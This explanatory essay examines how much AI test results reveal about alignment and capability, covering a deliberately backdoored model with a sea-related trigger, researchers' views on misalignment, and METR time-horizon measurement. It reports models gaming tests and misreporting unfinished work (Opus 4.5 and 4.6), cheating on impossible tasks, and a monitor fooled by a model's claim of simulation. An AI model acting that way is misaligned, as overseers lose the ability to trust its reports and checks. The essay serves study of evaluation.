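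A failed test can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous models fail a test 5% of the time while safe models fail it 0.1% of the time. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only slightly, to about 9.6%, but a failure raises it to 85%.

### Building a dangerous model to check the test

Nobody knows how often a dangerous model would pass a given test, but researchers can deliberately train a misaligned model and run the test on it. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described one such model in a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained it on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when they asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when they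 asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a question mentions the sea. A test of 1,000 questions that never mention the sea can't detect this fault, because the model would pass as reliably as a safe one. If ten of the questions did mention the sea, and the model had a 30% chance of misbehaving on each, it would pass only 2.8% of the time. A pass would then lower the estimated probability that the model has this fault from 10% to 0.3%. But testers would include those ten questions only if they had already thought of the sea as a possible trigger.

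The same calculation applies to Anthropic's copy of the Hugging Face attack. A model as prone to attack as the version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat would practically never get through 50 runs without attacking. A model that attacks in 1% of runs would get through all 50 without attacking 61% of the time, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance they were testing such a model should lower that only to 6.3% after a clean result.

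### Three views of current models

People who have looked at much the same models disagree about how well aligned those models are, and disagree even more about what that means for later models.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. For example, if a model's errors become half as common but each does ten times as much damage, the expected harm rises fivefold. Barak writes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules, but that developers still haven't solved dishonesty, reward hacking or deliberate attacks.

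Barak's forecast assumes that two patterns in observed behaviour will continue. Average results have been improving, and nobody has seen much scheming or collusion between models, so developers can use models to monitor each other. Barak acknowledges that if models did start to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already have a lot of situational awareness. Monitoring can also fail without collusion, as it did when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

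Barak disagrees with people who think current alignment is good enough for an AI system to do the remaining alignment research. He thinks progress will need many rounds of experiments, which AI can help with without being "a magic bullet". Meanwhile, he expects companies to keep using models for higher-stakes work.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, was more critical of the models themselves. Greenblatt reported that on long, difficult projects, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without checking anything new. Its summary described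 this as keeping the program compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. The cause is probably training that rewards answers for looking successful when graders can't easily tell whether they really are. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work.

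This evidence comes from one person's experience with the kind of work that average tests mostly leave out. Greenblatt notes that most people use the models on easier tasks and watch them more closely. So the evidence shows that the failure rate can be high on hard-to-check work, but not how common such failures are overall.

Greenblatt's forecast assumes that graders will keep rewarding appearances wherever they can't check the substance. Greenblatt sees a 70% chance that these problems will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear, but thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work where even experts disagree about what is good. Research on controlling much more capable AI is work of that kind, and Greenblatt expects developers to hand most of it over to AI.

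Almost any ordinary test result is equally likely (a likelihood ratio of 1) in two of the futures that Greenblatt sketches. Models are well aligned in "Easyland", while in "Lurkville" they are scheming. The two futures look the same from outside as long as the scheming models keep waiting and nobody catches them.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has made the most confident recent statement that alignment will turn out well by default. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn to understand human values from their training text, and that progress is gradual enough for developers to fail many times and learn from each failure. The argument therefore relies on the good behaviour of current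 models and assumes that no future model will gain a decisive advantage before people notice what is wrong with it.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also became more optimistic. In January 2026, Dalrymple lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. By the rule above, this change requires evidence about 8 to 19 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't.

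Good average behaviour alone can hardly provide evidence that strong, because many pessimists also expected models below human level to behave well. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Good behaviour does count against the more specific worry that AI might never learn to understand human values. Leading researchers were still debating this in 2019, and today's models clearly understand those values fairly well. Dalrymple's estimate may also reflect other evidence, such as progress in using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

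All three views predict that current models will do well on ordinary tests, so another good average result should do little to change anyone's view. The low rates of cheating that Gray Swan measured for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in December 2026 fit all three views, because those tests used ordinary tasks. Results on hard-to-check work would be more informative, because Greenblatt and the optimists expect different results there.

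### Time horizons

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also depend heavily on averages. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which is usually several times longer than the model needs. METR runs the model on many tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to its success rate at each length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

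In 2025, the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

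The growth in time horizons has surprised even people who study it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, she already considered this forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by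 the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

### From half the time to 99%

A 50% success rate is too low for most important work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a way to calculate it instead. It suggests that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

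If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T₅₀. The horizon for any other success rate p is therefore

T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 1/69 as long. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

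The early data fitted this reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. But METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of about 0.07. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes a correction to its method in March, so the second ratio is rough. It is still far below 0.32.

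Ord earlier assumed that agents fail at a constant rate, but has since concluded that they "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Ord drew on an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves, which allow the failure rate to rise or fall. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

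For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate means that more of the failures happen on short tasks. The table shows what different curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. METR's curve is logistic on a logarithmic time scale, and its steepness varies by model.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 11.4 hours | 22 minutes |
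| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 6.0 hours | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| METR's curve, as steep as the first estimate for Opus 4.6 | 2.9 hours | 24 seconds |

All five curves have the same 50% horizon, but the highest 99% horizon is almost 90 times the lowest. None of the figures in the last column is a measurement, and the 50% horizon alone can't show which is closest to the true value.

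### Difficult minutes or difficult tasks

Zhao shows that the success curve can't be used to infer how the failure rate changes within a task either. Suppose the failure rate is constant throughout each task, but the half-life is 1 hour for the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours for the easy half. The overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The failure rate seems to fall over time only because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as task length increases. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart could expect 99% success on easy tasks up to 14 minutes long, but only on hard tasks up to 52 seconds long.

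Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard and the model succeeds half the time, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Models A and B differ in the same way, but across queries instead of tasks. METR's data fall between these two cases. On tasks of about the length of its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However, each task was usually run only six times, and six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

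Even repeated runs don't test the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on two open models by asking for either a set number of steps or twice as many, then comparing accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, the model was less accurate on the shared steps when it had more steps to do. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

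The constant rate does better in some controlled tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined 10,664 runs and found that a constant chance of failure per step was the best of three simple descriptions in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff shape, and strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length, then failed. A test that stops just short of such a cliff would not reveal it. The constant rate is therefore a useful rule of thumb for moderate success rates, but a poor basis for claims about rates of 99% or more.

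### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Greenblatt expects the problems to last on this kind of work, but poor results alone don't show whether a model lacks the ability or fails to use it.

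Results from inside companies are lower too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

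*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks are badly misleading. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and about 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 times the first estimate and 177 times the second.

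An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or badly described, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant failure rate, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon almost fourfold. Such tasks can explain only part of a gap of more than a hundredfold, but they are also part of real work, and in earlier incidents some models started to break rules when given impossible tasks.

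### Useful before it is measurable

The two kinds of forecast are connected, because people decide how much to delegate to a model mainly by how often it succeeds. An 80% success rate can be enough if checking the results and redoing the failures takes less work than doing everything by hand. The rate of severe failures hardly affects that decision until one happens.

If a company gives 10,000 week-long projects a year to a model that succeeds on 80% of them and does serious damage in 1 out of 5,000, it should expect two cases of serious damage a year and has an 86% chance of at least one. By the rule of three, a developer who wanted to show beforehand that the rate was below 1 in 5,000 would need 15,000 independent test projects without serious damage. That much work would take a person about 300 years, and someone would also have to check what the model did in each project. METR's standard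 evaluation has about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. Real use would probably be the first trial large enough to reveal the problem.

If the chance of serious damage per hour of human-equivalent work stays the same and the projects AI models take on become ten times longer in a year, the chance per project also rises about tenfold. A developer would have to cut the hourly rate by 90% over that year to keep the risk per project constant. Each test project would also be ten times as long.

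OpenAI has already had a milder version of this experience. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees found new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This supports Garriga-Alonso's point that developers can fail and learn, because the failures were visible and the company could still stop. But the model was already good enough for employees to use before anyone had measured those failures.

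Human supervision still limits the danger. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But people intervene partly because the model can't yet finish alone, so interventions will probably become rarer as its average results improve, even if its rare failures don't become less frequent.

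### How risk reports argue for safety

Developers and outside evaluators use test results in two main ways to argue that a model poses little risk. The first is to show that it lacks the necessary abilities. In November 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create these risks. It found that the new model's 50% horizon was 162 minutes (likely range 75 to 350), in line with the existing trend. It also found no important changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could access, and concluded that the risk was low.

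An average result is strong evidence about whether a model could do months of research alone. A model with that ability would almost certainly have a time horizon of more than six hours, unless it was deliberately hiding its abilities. The likelihood ratio for a low score is therefore small, and such a score should greatly lower the estimated risk.

The argument stops working as models improve. A year later, the reported horizon was about 15 times as long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The argument also relies on small changes, and this part is weaker for rare behaviour than for ability, as the jump in extremist content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 showed.

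Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue that it won't cause that harm or that safeguards will stop it. In a report quoted by Redwood Research, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "on essentially every dimension we can measure, the best-aligned model" the company had released. Greenblatt gives several reasons to discount this. Developers train and select models partly by these same measures, so scores can improve faster than alignment does. Fixed tests also get easier as models improve, while misbehaviour tends to appear on tasks near the limit of a model's abilities. Even when clearly told not to cheat, Mythos Preview did so on impossible tasks about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

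Readers should also consider which results might be missing from a report. METR notes that OpenAI had to review and approve its post before publication. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed the findings, but selective publication can greatly weaken evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test. If a developer runs five independent tests like this and publishes only one that the model passed, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The published pass would then lower a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous to about 7%, compared with 2.2% if the developer had run only one test.

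A risk report could help readers most by listing every test the developer ran and the share of deliberately misaligned models that passed each one. Readers who disagree about the initial 10% could then start from their own figure and work out how much the results should change it.
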